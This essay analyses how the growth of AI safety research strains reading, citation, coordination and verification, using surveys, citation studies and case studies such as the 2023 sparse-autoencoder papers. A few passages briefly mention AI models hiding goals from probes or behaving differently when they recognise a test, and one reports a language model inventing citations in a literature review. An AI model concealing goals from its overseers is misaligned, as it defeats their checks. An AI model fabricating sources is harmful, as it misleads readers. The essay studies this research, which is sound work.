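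Even a fast reader could not keep up with AI safety research in the broad sense. ETO counted roughly 56,000 articles for 2019 to 2024, an average of about 9,300 a year. At half an hour each, one year's articles would take 4,700 hours to read, or nearly ten times the annual reading budget. Reading only the articles with an American author would still take about 1,000 hours for each year of output.

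### How much scientists read

Surveys suggest that 480 hours is optimistic. *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (Tenopir, King and colleagues, 2015) compares surveys of American academics going back to 1977. Respondents estimated how many articles they had read beyond the title and abstract in the past month, and how long they had spent on the last one they read. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019) reports a 2018 survey with similar questions. The last column multiplies the two averages.

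| Survey | Articles read per year | Minutes per article | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| 2012 | 264 | 31 | 136 |
| 2018, international | 239 | 59 | 234 |

Between 1977 and 2005, academics nearly doubled the number of articles they read, mostly by spending less time on each. Then both trends levelled off. Tenopir and colleagues suggested that half an hour may be about the least time anyone needs to read an article usefully. They thought people could not keep reading more articles in less time unless "reading" came to include text mining and help from machines. If they are right, a person with 480 hours can read at most about 960 papers unaided.

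The 2018 figures come from a different kind of sample, so they don't show that academics had started reading more slowly. An engineering society, a publisher and a research-funding service invited people in many countries, and 606 gave usable answers. A few heavy readers also raise the averages. The median respondent read ten articles a month, about half the average, and the median time per article was 30 minutes. The 2012 survey had a response rate of just under 8%, which makes it less reliable. But *Scholarly Reading and the Value of Academic Library Collections* (2014) reports a similar average, 22 articles a month, from a 2011 survey of more than 2,000 British academics.

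In 2018, 37% of the articles respondents had most recently read were more than a year old, and about a third of all readings were rereadings. An average respondent would therefore have read at most about 150 new articles in a year. That is close to the 160 that the time budget allows at three hours each, and less than a sixth of the 999 safety papers from 2026.

A full-time safety researcher may well have more time than these respondents, two thirds of whom spent less than half their working time on research and writing. But finding papers takes time too. *WisPaper* (2025), which describes an AI search tool for scientists, estimates that it takes one to two hours a day in fast-moving fields. The tool's makers have an interest in a high estimate and give no source for theirs. If the estimate is right, looking for new papers would take 240 to 480 hours a year, and the upper figure would use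 up all the time available for reading them.

### What a filter leaves out

Researchers usually cope by using a filter, a rule for choosing which papers to read. A reader could, for instance, read only papers linked to the safety organisations and funders that the LessWrong survey tracked. In 2026 that would mean 150 papers. Even at three hours each, they would take 450 hours, which fits the budget. But the reader would miss 804 of the 954 papers checked, or 84%.

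How much this matters depends on how good the 804 papers are, and the reader cannot judge that without opening some of them. The remaining 30 hours would be enough to read ten, chosen at random. If a tenth of the 804 were worth reading, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. Finding nothing useful in the sample would be only weak evidence that the filter was working, because even if a quarter of the 804 (about 200 papers) were valuable, a random ten would include none of them 6% of the time.

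Looking at every abstract first would probably be better. Shah needed around five minutes to decide whether something belonged in his newsletter. At that speed, checking all 999 papers would take 83 hours, leaving enough time to read 132 in full. The reader would finish slightly fewer papers than with the affiliation filter but would know roughly what everyone else had worked on. They would still miss papers whose abstracts don't show why they matter, and the time needed to check abstracts doubles whenever the number of papers does.

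Safety researchers have mostly said that they filter the literature by their own interests, as Larks and Shah both did in 2021, and Shah warned his readers about it. A newcomer who relied on either of them would have seen a selection shaped by his interests, probably without noticing how much was missing.

### Citations in large fields

Another common filter is to read what others cite. This works only if enough people have read widely and cited what they found useful, and there is evidence that it fails in large fields.

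Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, in 241 subjects. They expected a flood of papers to hold back new ideas in two ways. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors have a reason to stay close to famous work. New ideas also compete for attention, and when they arrive too fast, none holds it long enough to spread through the field.

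The citation patterns fit this. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The estimates for all subjects together show other changes:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
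|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% by citations | 9 years | | under 1 year |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |

The measure in the last row counts a paper as disruptive if the later papers that cite it mostly don't cite the older work it drew on. A paper published in a large field was less likely to reach the top at all, so the middle row is not the good news it may appear to be. The papers that did reach the top got there too quickly for readers to have found them gradually through other papers' references. To reach the top in a large field, an author probably needs to be well known already or to get a lot of publicity straight away.

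These findings are all correlations, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. The most obvious is a field's age. A young field may try many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, and then grow because of them, so its success would explain both the growth and the fixed rankings. But Chu and Evans did find an effect of field size beyond the effect of time. They also found that veteran researchers cited the famous papers more when their field was publishing more, so the pattern is not just due to how newer generations learned the subject.

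Reading overload is also only one possible mechanism. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* describes how biologists keep studying the same human genes while neglecting promising ones. Its possible reasons include the knowledge and reagents already available, the career prospects of junior researchers, and grants. A biologist could have read about a neglected gene and still have good practical reasons not to work on it.

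A field can keep advancing while its most-cited papers stay the same. The most-cited article in molecular biology, a 1976 paper describing a way to measure protein, has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

Whether the result applies to AI safety depends partly on how broadly the field is defined. The three conferences accepted about 1,000 narrow-sense papers in 2026, which is at the small end of the range, where rankings still change a lot and nearly half of papers are disruptive. Broad-sense research, at about 9,300 articles a year, is near the middle column. But safety researchers also read and cite general AI research, which has hundreds of thousands of articles a year. The data end in 2014, so they are not direct evidence of how the field works now.

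The type of result probably also matters. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, calls the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools and techniques that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning. By that reasoning, a new jailbreak should spread quickly through the safety field, because anyone with access to a model can try it in an afternoon. A theoretical argument about how a future system might deceive its overseers can't be tested this way, so its spread depends much more on people taking the time to read it.

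### Attention in computer science since 2017

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over all the keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed flat until 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. The same measure for citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

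This shows that computer science as a whole became more concentrated, but AI research itself may not have narrowed. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period, which alone could make AI vocabulary more dominant even if AI papers stayed as varied. Computing power, investment and commercial demand also grew during those years, so the timing is not enough to show that the Transformer caused the change.

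The study also tracked people who changed their main subfield from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 such moves between AI, systems and theory, 54% ended in AI. The other 46% include everyone who moved out of AI, so the net flow into AI may be much smaller. Lu and colleagues describe the people most likely to move in as mid-career, with a peak at "age 31.8". However, their supplement counts age from a person's first publication, which would put the peak near the end of a normal career.

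Peer reviewers have become less confident in their own reviews. On a five-point scale, their average self-rated confidence fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025, across 73,089 reviews. Lu and colleagues suggest that many newcomers have joined the pool of reviewers and that organisers struggle to match papers with experts. If so, reviewers increasingly lack the background to assess the papers they are given. Lu and colleagues adjusted for differences in scale and report a decline at both AI and other venues, but part of the fall could still come from a change in which venues were included. ICLR is the only venue on their list with a date before 2021, and most of the others appear only from 2023.

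Their boldest claim is that each breakthrough uses up ideas faster than the one before. To test it, they counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and as dead after three years below that threshold. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rose and then fell below what their model predicted. It fell more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular. They admit that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a firm conclusion about language models. Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words or give an old method a new name.

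Nobody has run this analysis on safety papers, but Silva's counts for agent foundations show something similar on a small scale. The number of papers on the topic hardly changed, while its share of all safety papers fell sharply. A researcher who sampled safety papers at random would have come across the topic regularly in 2020 and almost never in 2025.

A field's famous papers can stay the same while its topics change quickly. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a system that summarises new AI papers every day, found 6,673 distinct topics over 35 months, with a median half-life of one month. Because the topic labels were so narrow, some topics probably continued under other names. Still, a researcher returning from six months of experiments could recognise all the standard references in a new paper but know little about its subject.

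### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the premise that each generation can inherit machines and buildings but has to learn everything else from the beginning. As knowledge accumulates, people take longer to learn enough to add something new. They can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by learning a narrower subject, which makes them depend on others.

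The invention of the microprocessor is an example of the second response. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. By one account, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for both responses in American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the trend held in all 36 technological categories. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone also became less likely to switch technological fields between patents, which suggests that they were specialising more. Jones could find ages for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample, so the result on age is less certain than the one on teams.

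Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge worked in larger teams and specialized more narrowly, but they were hardly any older when they started. His explanation is that people choose between fields, so a field that required many more years of study for the same income would lose recruits. People therefore study about the same amount in any field, and in a field with more accumulated knowledge that study covers a smaller area.

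AI safety seems to fit this last result better than the general prediction of longer training. Fellowships of about three months bring many people into the field, and they can start contributing quickly because they learn one topic, such as how to test a model for a particular fault. Knowledge may also accumulate less in AI safety than in engineering. Some of it goes out of date when developers change how they build models, so a newcomer in 2026 can skip much of what a newcomer in 2019 had to learn. But nobody has measured specialisation or team size among safety researchers as Jones did for inventors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

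### The case for reading only one's own area

Someone could accept these figures and still deny that there is a problem, because no one reads all the literature in a large science. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) cites a 2010 article by Bastian and colleagues, who found that it was getting hard to keep up even with the systematic reviews in medicine, let alone the studies they summarise. Medicine has still made a lot of progress since then.

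Scientists can also learn about important work without reading everything. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price described "invisible colleges", informal groups of scientists who know each other and exchange results before publishing them. Early alignment research looks much like one, with a few prolific writers on the forums and a lot of discussion in private documents. Members of such a group hear about important results from colleagues and can safely ignore most of the rest.

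In many subfields, a specialist could still keep up with the literature. The LessWrong survey found 164 conference papers on scalable oversight from 2019 to 2026. Reading them at three hours each would take 492 hours, so a specialist could finish them in about a year. Interpretability is the main exception. Its 400 or more papers a year would take at least 1,200 hours at that speed, or about 200 at half an hour each, though most interpretability researchers need only some of them.

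Most papers probably matter little, but citation counts are poor evidence for this. The less-cited half of papers in a large field receive about a fifth of the citations, but if Chu and Evans are right, some of those papers are good ones that nobody had time to notice. The reading surveys don't settle the question either. Respondents in 2012 called fewer than 1% of the articles they had read a waste of time, but they had chosen those articles themselves.

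Invisible colleges also help only their members. Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's sample had written only one of its papers. Many of them probably have no regular contact with specialists, so their results are less likely to spread by word of mouth, and they may not hear about results that affect their own work.

One researcher interviewed for *LitForager* (2025) starts with literature surveys or seminal papers when completely new to a field. But *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) reports that even experienced researchers now have trouble keeping up with the surveys. Seminal papers are easier to find but usually old, and in AI safety their conclusions may apply to models that nobody uses any more.

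### A question that crosses subfields

Specialising is hardest to justify for questions that span several subfields. For example, a company may want to know whether a model it trained is hiding a goal. An interpretability researcher could train a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity, and find none.

A specialist who knew everything about probes could still give the company the wrong answer about whether this is reassuring, because that depends on work in other subfields. Research on alignment training might show that the company's training method can teach a model to hide the signs that probes detect. Research on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, could show how often such a probe finds a hidden goal that is known to be there. Work on scheming might show that models behave differently when they recognise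 a test. If the probe could have missed something, the company also needs to know about monitoring and control, which might limit the damage.

Together with scalable oversight, these subfields account for 1,379 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong survey, or 59%. At three hours each, reading them all would take more than eight years of the budget. Most would have no bearing on the question. If one in ten did, reading those would take about 414 hours, and finding them by going through all the abstracts, at Shah's five minutes each, would take another 115. The total for this one question is 529 hours, slightly more than a year's budget.

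Some relevant papers would still be missing, including most of the work on control, which rarely appears at the three conferences. Others would be hard to recognise as relevant, like the 2021 paper on imitation learning that dealt with mesa-optimisers without using the word.

Researchers in other sciences also seem to have trouble looking beyond their own area. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that new biomedical discoveries are more likely to come from facts that are already close together in the scientific landscape. It suggests that scientists may choose nearby facts out of habit, which could isolate fields from one another. The study concerns biomedicine, but safety researchers have the same reason to stay close to what they know, since looking further takes time they don't have.

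A team can divide up the reading, as Jones's inventors divided the knowledge behind a patent. Five or six people with 480 hours each could cover all the relevant subfields at half an hour a paper and still have time to study the best papers properly. But they would still have to connect what they read. The interpretability researcher would have to mention which kind of probe the company was using, and the colleague who followed alignment training would have to know enough about probes to see that a paper from last month had made the result unreliable.

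## What the growth costs the field in coordination

A team that divides up its reading has to talk, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of people. The number of possible pairs among n people is

n(n − 1) / 2

because each person can pair with n − 1 others, which counts every pair twice. Thirty people make 435 pairs. The 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 estimate make 604,450. If every pair talked for one hour a year, each of the thirty would spend 29 hours on it, but each of the 1,100 would spend 1,099 hours, more than half of a full-time year.

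Nobody needs to be in contact with everyone else in the field. An interpretability researcher has little to discuss with most people who campaign for AI laws, and one talk can reach hundreds of people at once. Working in groups reduces the number of contacts further. Suppose the 1,100 people form 110 groups of ten, everyone talks within their own group, and one representative from each group keeps in touch with the other representatives. That takes 4,950 pairs inside the groups and 5,995 between them, less than 2% of all possible pairs. With an intermediary such as Shah's newsletter, each group needs only one link to the newsletter, so the links between groups fall to 110.

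But groups and intermediaries lose information. In the example, a result goes from a researcher to the group's contact, then to another group's contact, then to the person who needs it. If 80% of what matters survives each of these three steps, only about half arrives (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An intermediary can also stop, as Larks and Shah both did.

The formula is more useful for estimating accidental duplication. Suppose each researcher picks one project at random from 1,000 equally good ideas. Any two have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same one, so 30 researchers would produce an average of 0.4 matching pairs, and 1,100 would produce about 604. If the number of good ideas also grew 37-fold, 1,100 researchers would produce only about 16 matching pairs, roughly the same rate per person as before. Growth therefore raises the rate of duplication per person only if the number of researchers grows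 faster than the number of good ideas, or if researchers crowd onto the same ideas.

### Casper's critique of interpretability research

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained models. In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, criticised the safety community's work in this area in a series of blog posts, which he also discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). He thought the community relied too much on personal ties and the Alignment Forum and was too isolated from other people working on the same problems. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. A 2022 survey he co-wrote had 21 subsections on methods for studying the inside of neural networks, and the safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four of them.

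Casper's main example is of two groups that, in his view, came to work on the same problem under different names. The problem is that a neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entanglement" between neurons in 2012, and a large literature on how to disentangle them followed. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues, whose approach became popular among safety researchers, described neurons that responded to unrelated things. By 2020 they were calling these neurons "polysemantic" and using the word "superposition". Casper wrote that the terminology had confused and limited him.

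Casper gave other examples. In 2022 safety researchers introduced a way to make neurons in the same layer compete, so that each would have a clearer meaning. He pointed out that AlexNet had used a form of this competition ten years earlier. He also thought that finding a deceptive model was nearly the same technical problem as finding a trojan, a hidden fault that someone has planted in a network. A reader called this a big stretch, arguing that whether something counts as deception depends on how the model reasons, and that a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one.

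Several readers agreed with the general complaint. One suggested that causal scrubbing, a method for testing an explanation of what a network computes, was another case of duplication because it resembled earlier academic work on causal abstraction. One of its developers replied that they had known the earlier work well and thought theirs was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it.

The most detailed reply argued that groups in any field often work on one idea under different names, and that their slightly different perspectives can help. It said that to show wasted effort, Casper would need an older paper that made the same points with very similar experiments. He didn't name one in his answer. Researchers at Anthropic later wrote that work on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as a representation has dimensions, while work on superposition looks for more.

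Casper made a good case that safety researchers cited too little related work and made it harder to find by using different terms. For example, someone searching for "superposition" would miss papers on "entanglement". His evidence that researchers wasted much effort is weaker. The field had only a few hundred technical staff at the time, so its size can't be the main reason for its isolation.

Common tests can help researchers compare methods even if they use different terms. Casper co-developed one that checks whether interpretability tools can find trojans. Some leading researchers now also work together across organisations. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

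### The sparse-autoencoder papers of autumn 2023

In autumn 2023, two teams published nearly the same method for dealing with polysemantic neurons. One team was at Anthropic, and the other was Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared at ICLR in 2024. Both teams started from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons.

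To find these directions, they each trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a list of activations from inside a language model into a longer list that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many entries at once. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable thing, such as apostrophes or Arabic text.

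*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a member of the team outside Anthropic, gives both formulas. That team used

x̂ = Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

and Anthropic used

x̂ = Vᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) + c

Here x is the original list and x̂ the rebuilt one. W and V are tables of learned numbers, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Anthropic's version has a separate table for rebuilding the list and one extra offset. The teams differed more in how they used the method:

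| | Huben and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Two, with 70 million and 410 million parameters | One, with roughly 13 million parameters |
| Layers | 6 and 24 | 1 |
| Where they took activations | The residual stream, which carries information between layers | The neurons inside a layer |
| Text used to train the autoencoder | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Autoencoder units that never activate | Left alone | Reset during training |

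The post calls the overlap "a form of replication" and says that both teams were probably pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work. The teams were not fully independent, though. Both followed an earlier report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a third researcher, and Sharkey was also on Huben's team. They studied language models trained on the same dataset and used the same automated technique to check whether features made sense. An error in anything they shared could have misled both teams.

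The overlap still seems to have been more useful than wasteful. The method was new, and one team's success could have been a quirk of its model. The two teams got it to work on different models and in different places inside them. Anthropic's team also found some of the same kinds of features as the other team, including one for German text.

A planned replication would have been more informative. The model, the location and the amount of training all differed, so if one team had failed, nobody could have told which difference caused the failure. If the teams had been in touch earlier, they could have changed one thing at a time.

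Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety research repeats earlier work. Casper chose his examples because they supported his argument, and two papers from one autumn are too few to give a rate. To estimate it, someone would have to draw a random sample of papers, search for earlier versions of each main result, and have experts judge how similar they were. The experts might disagree, as Casper and his readers did. The sample would also miss projects that teams dropped after someone else published first. These are probably the most wasteful cases, because they don't produce a second result to compare with the first.

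### Co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers

Larger research communities can also split into separate groups. In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller reported that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Of the 6,442 conference papers they classified by keyword, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms, and 609 had both. They then mapped who had written with whom among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

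Of the co-authorship ties counted, 83.1% joined two people on the same side, safety or ethics. If authors who used only safety terms and authors who used only ethics terms had chosen one another at random, the share would have been about half, so the separation is real. But 51% of the repeat authors had used both kinds of term. If the calculation had only two groups, the 83.1% exactly matches the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). Either the calculation left out the mixed authors or it assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would exclude the people most likely to connect the two communities.

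Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. They measured how many of these chains ran through the best-connected authors, then repeated this on two artificial networks. One kept the real co-author ties but shuffled the safety and ethics labels, and the other rewired the ties while keeping each person's number of co-authors.

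| Chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors, about 46 people | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5%, about 228 people | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

A few people connect the two sides, but they would connect almost any two groups in this network. With random labels, the top 5% of authors are still on 86.4% of the chains. According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers make these connections, but the table is about authors. The abstract also describes the connections as extremely fragile, with the removal of the best-connected authors doing far more damage than in the artificial networks, but by the table's measure the real network lost less than either artificial network.

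The distance between the communities is also modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher could reach each other, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. Ethics researchers were slightly less connected among themselves than with safety researchers, at 15.0% of pairs. At seven steps, the separation between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

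Co-authorship also doesn't measure how much researchers read and cite people they never write with. Because the study combines all papers from 2020 to 2025, it can't show whether the gap widened as the field grew. Still, a lack of contact could be a problem where the two sides study similar things. Ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability are both trying to understand models whose workings are hidden. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that both sides could use, such as one that checks whether a model resists jailbreaks and also treats different groups fairly.

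### Results that nobody else has checked

Checking someone else's result takes time away from new work, and conference reviewers with several papers each can rarely rerun the experiments. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of independent checks in ten alignment papers. Four were on training models from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

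Finding none in ten does not mean that the true share is zero. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8%. When none of n papers has the feature, the upper limit of this kind of interval is

z² / (n + z²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For ten papers that gives 3.84 / 13.84, or 27.8%. If a tenth of all alignment papers cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain none 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a fifth did, this would happen 11% of the time. The sample is therefore good evidence that most papers do not cite such checks, but it can't distinguish a field where nobody does from one where a tenth of papers do. Navaie plans to examine at least 30 papers, and if none of 30 had a check, the upper limit would fall to 11.4%.

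The interval also assumes a random sample and correct coding. Only one person coded the pilot, and Navaie presents it as indicative until the larger study is finished.

A more basic problem is that a paper can't cite a replication that hasn't happened yet. The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Huben's team would have scored zero, even though Anthropic soon published similar results. Searching later papers for attempts to repeat each claim would measure verification better. The pilot mainly shows that teams seldom get an outside check before they publish.

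Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on several practices, including independent verification. In the table of results, verification averaged 0.75 for the four papers on human feedback and 1 for the single papers on interpretability and robustness. Only the two red-teaming papers scored 0. These scores contradict Navaie's statement that verification was "near zero" in every subfield. The scoring was more generous than in the pilot because it gave partial credit and counted material released so that others could test the claim.

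Independent checks are hard to arrange because a laboratory that pays for them falls behind competitors that do not. Navaie suggests that conferences require them for important safety claims, and that funders set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute well-known results. This funding would also give researchers a reason to read other people's work closely, though funders would still have to know which results mattered most.

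### Choosing without an overview

Unfamiliar names hurt newcomers most, because they don't know which other terms to search for. One reader of Casper's critique had just moved into interpretability and spent a week skimming the wider literature on explainable AI. In a twelve-week fellowship, a week of searching is worthwhile if more than one in twelve projects would otherwise repeat old work, assuming the search catches every duplicate and a duplicate project is worth nothing. Nobody knows whether the actual rate is above or below that. The advice to start projects right away may therefore be right for some fellows, especially since most duplicates still teach them something.

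Mentors have a similar problem. They have to suggest projects that are small enough for a beginner and that nobody has done, while many other mentors are suggesting projects too. About 2,000 fellows are expected across all programmes in 2026, so several could easily start on the same obvious follow-up to a popular paper. A mentor who knows one topic well can prevent this within that topic but will have more trouble spotting an equivalent project under another name. Asking other mentors helps, but it takes time away from supervising.

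Funders need to know whether a proposal repeats finished work and whether another funder is already paying for something similar. Larks's reviews used to help donors with this. Grantmakers can ask specialists instead, but they may be the applicants' friends or competitors. Relying on the applicant's reputation is easier. Navaie describes a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community relied heavily on trust and reputation and was at risk of becoming an intellectual monoculture. Reputation can be a reasonable guide to whether someone will do good work, but it doesn't show much about whether the work is new, and relying on it puts unknown applicants at a disadvantage.

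### The case for less coordination

A less coordinated field may explore more approaches, which is valuable when nobody knows which will work. If each approach has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five approaches and 65% with ten. A field that agreed to concentrate on its favourite approach would give up most of this benefit. Navaie cites a 2025 critique by Williams, who warns that conformity and deference to status in the alignment community could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas" and wants more decentralised research by a much wider range of people.

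Repetition can also lead to new ideas. One of Casper's critics argued that people never see everything that follows from what they already know, so describing an old idea in new terms can help them notice something they had missed. Casper accepted that this sometimes happens but doubted it had in the cases he described. Working on a problem without reading the earlier solutions can also teach a researcher how to solve similar problems.

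However, the calculation depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. The two sparse-autoencoder teams worked separately but had followed the same report, so both would probably have failed if its main idea had been wrong. Casper wanted safety researchers to read outside their community partly so that their bets would be less correlated. More contact with people who think differently can therefore add variety.

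It is unclear how much variety the field's growth has added. Most safety papers at the big conferences fall into a few subfields, and larger fields tend to concentrate their citations on the same famous work. But small topics have not necessarily disappeared. Agent foundations, for example, has a smaller share of papers than before, but the number of papers has not fallen. The added researchers seem to have gone mostly into popular areas, though they may be trying different methods there that don't show up in the subfield labels.

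Teams could also list their current projects publicly without agreeing on priorities or having anyone assign topics. Others could then repeat a project on purpose or choose something neglected. Some teams would refuse because they feared a competitor would finish first or because their work was sensitive. A list would also draw people to topics that already looked popular.

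## 2023 to 2026: surveys, databases and AI readers as substitutes for reading

The shallow review, a survey of technical AI safety research that a small team has published every year since 2023, is the closest thing the field has to a public list of who is working on what. The first edition was mostly an index of any line of work that its main author had heard of and that at least one person had recently been doing. The team wrote that nobody, including them, had read all of the material, and that the post probably still contained more than ten inaccurate claims. It was far too long to read from start to finish, so they expected people to search it.

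The reviewers call their reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spend little time on each entry, about an hour for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours for the 2025 review.

The 2025 edition covers December 2024 to November 2025 and came out in mid-December. According to *Methodology*, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum and all LessWrong posts about AI. They added links from four other people's lists, a year of Twitter and some conference pages, which brought the total to about 3,300.

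A language model then removed links that looked irrelevant and provisionally sorted the rest by research agenda. The team checked and re-sorted the remaining links by hand, then divided about 70 agendas among themselves to write up. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and the team then asked 50 researchers to skim the parts they knew best.

The final version has about 800 links. At two hours per entry, 70 entries take 140 hours, or about ten minutes per link, including writing time. That is enough to read an abstract and look at the main results. The real total must be a good deal higher, since collecting the links and dealing with reviewers' comments also took time.

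The 2023 edition had about 200 links and the 2024 edition had about 300. The team attribute the jump to 800 both to the field's growth and to looking harder. They estimate that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have raised 300 links only to 360, so looking harder probably explains most of the increase. They also expect that a list this detailed will eventually take too much work to make by hand, even with help from language models.

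### What the shallow reviews contain and leave out

Each entry covers an agenda, which can be a tightly organised programme at one company or a loose collection of people using similar methods. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025) describes safeguards as layers of defence around a model, such as classifiers and monitors that detect and block jailbreaks. It then gives a theory of change, the reason the work might prevent harm: enough strong layers could stop attacks even if the model underneath stays vulnerable.

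The entry names 15 people and classes the work as engineering. It gives the "target case" as average, meaning the work should help if alignment turns out to be neither easy nor extremely hard. Entries in the series also list recent papers, funders, published criticisms and a rough estimate of full-time-equivalent staff, often a range as wide as 10 to 50.

This gives a newcomer people to contact and objections to think about, which are hard to get from an abstract. The team also list agendas that had no public output during the year and a "graveyard" of those known to be inactive. In 2024 the graveyard included FHI and OpenAI's Superalignment team. A database of papers can't easily show that a team has dissolved, because the team's old papers stay in it.

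The 2024 edition also listed publicly announced funding for many entries, to help funders see what others had already paid for. The team found these figures hard to collect and dropped them in 2025, so grantmakers lost some of the information they most needed to avoid funding the same work twice.

The reviews leave out policy, strategy and most work on misuse, as well as anything shared only in private documents or chat groups. The team try to include early-stage ideas but say they mostly fail, so the reviews favour work that is already developed enough for a paper. They also warn that their coverage of criticisms is probably poor, and that leaving out a researcher or paper is not strong evidence of irrelevance.

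The 2025 edition covers AI control much more completely than interpretability. It lists 22 outputs on control from one year, while the LessWrong survey found only nine control papers at the three big conferences in eight years. The edition has about 200 links on interpretability, but Silva's data imply 400 or more papers on the topic at the conferences alone.

The 60 reviewers missed some errors in the 2025 edition. After it came out, someone from AE Studio pointed out that the three papers listed in the company's entry had working links but titles that seemed to be invented. The entry also listed a criticism that did not appear to exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. A language model had probably made these up, since the team wrote the review themselves but used a model to extract details such as titles. The AE Studio reader could spot the errors immediately, but someone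 new to the field would probably have gone looking for the criticism.

The team don't comment on quality. One person told them not to publish the 2024 edition, because its length would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The team disagreed but warned readers that "activity is not the same as progress".

A 2026 edition would be due in December if the team kept to the same schedule. The team has also considered updating the review continuously instead of once a year. With an annual edition, a paper from early December is not listed until a year later.

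### Two expert reports

The two best-known expert reports involve far more people than the shallow review. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. A team of more than 30, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, along with senior researchers, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

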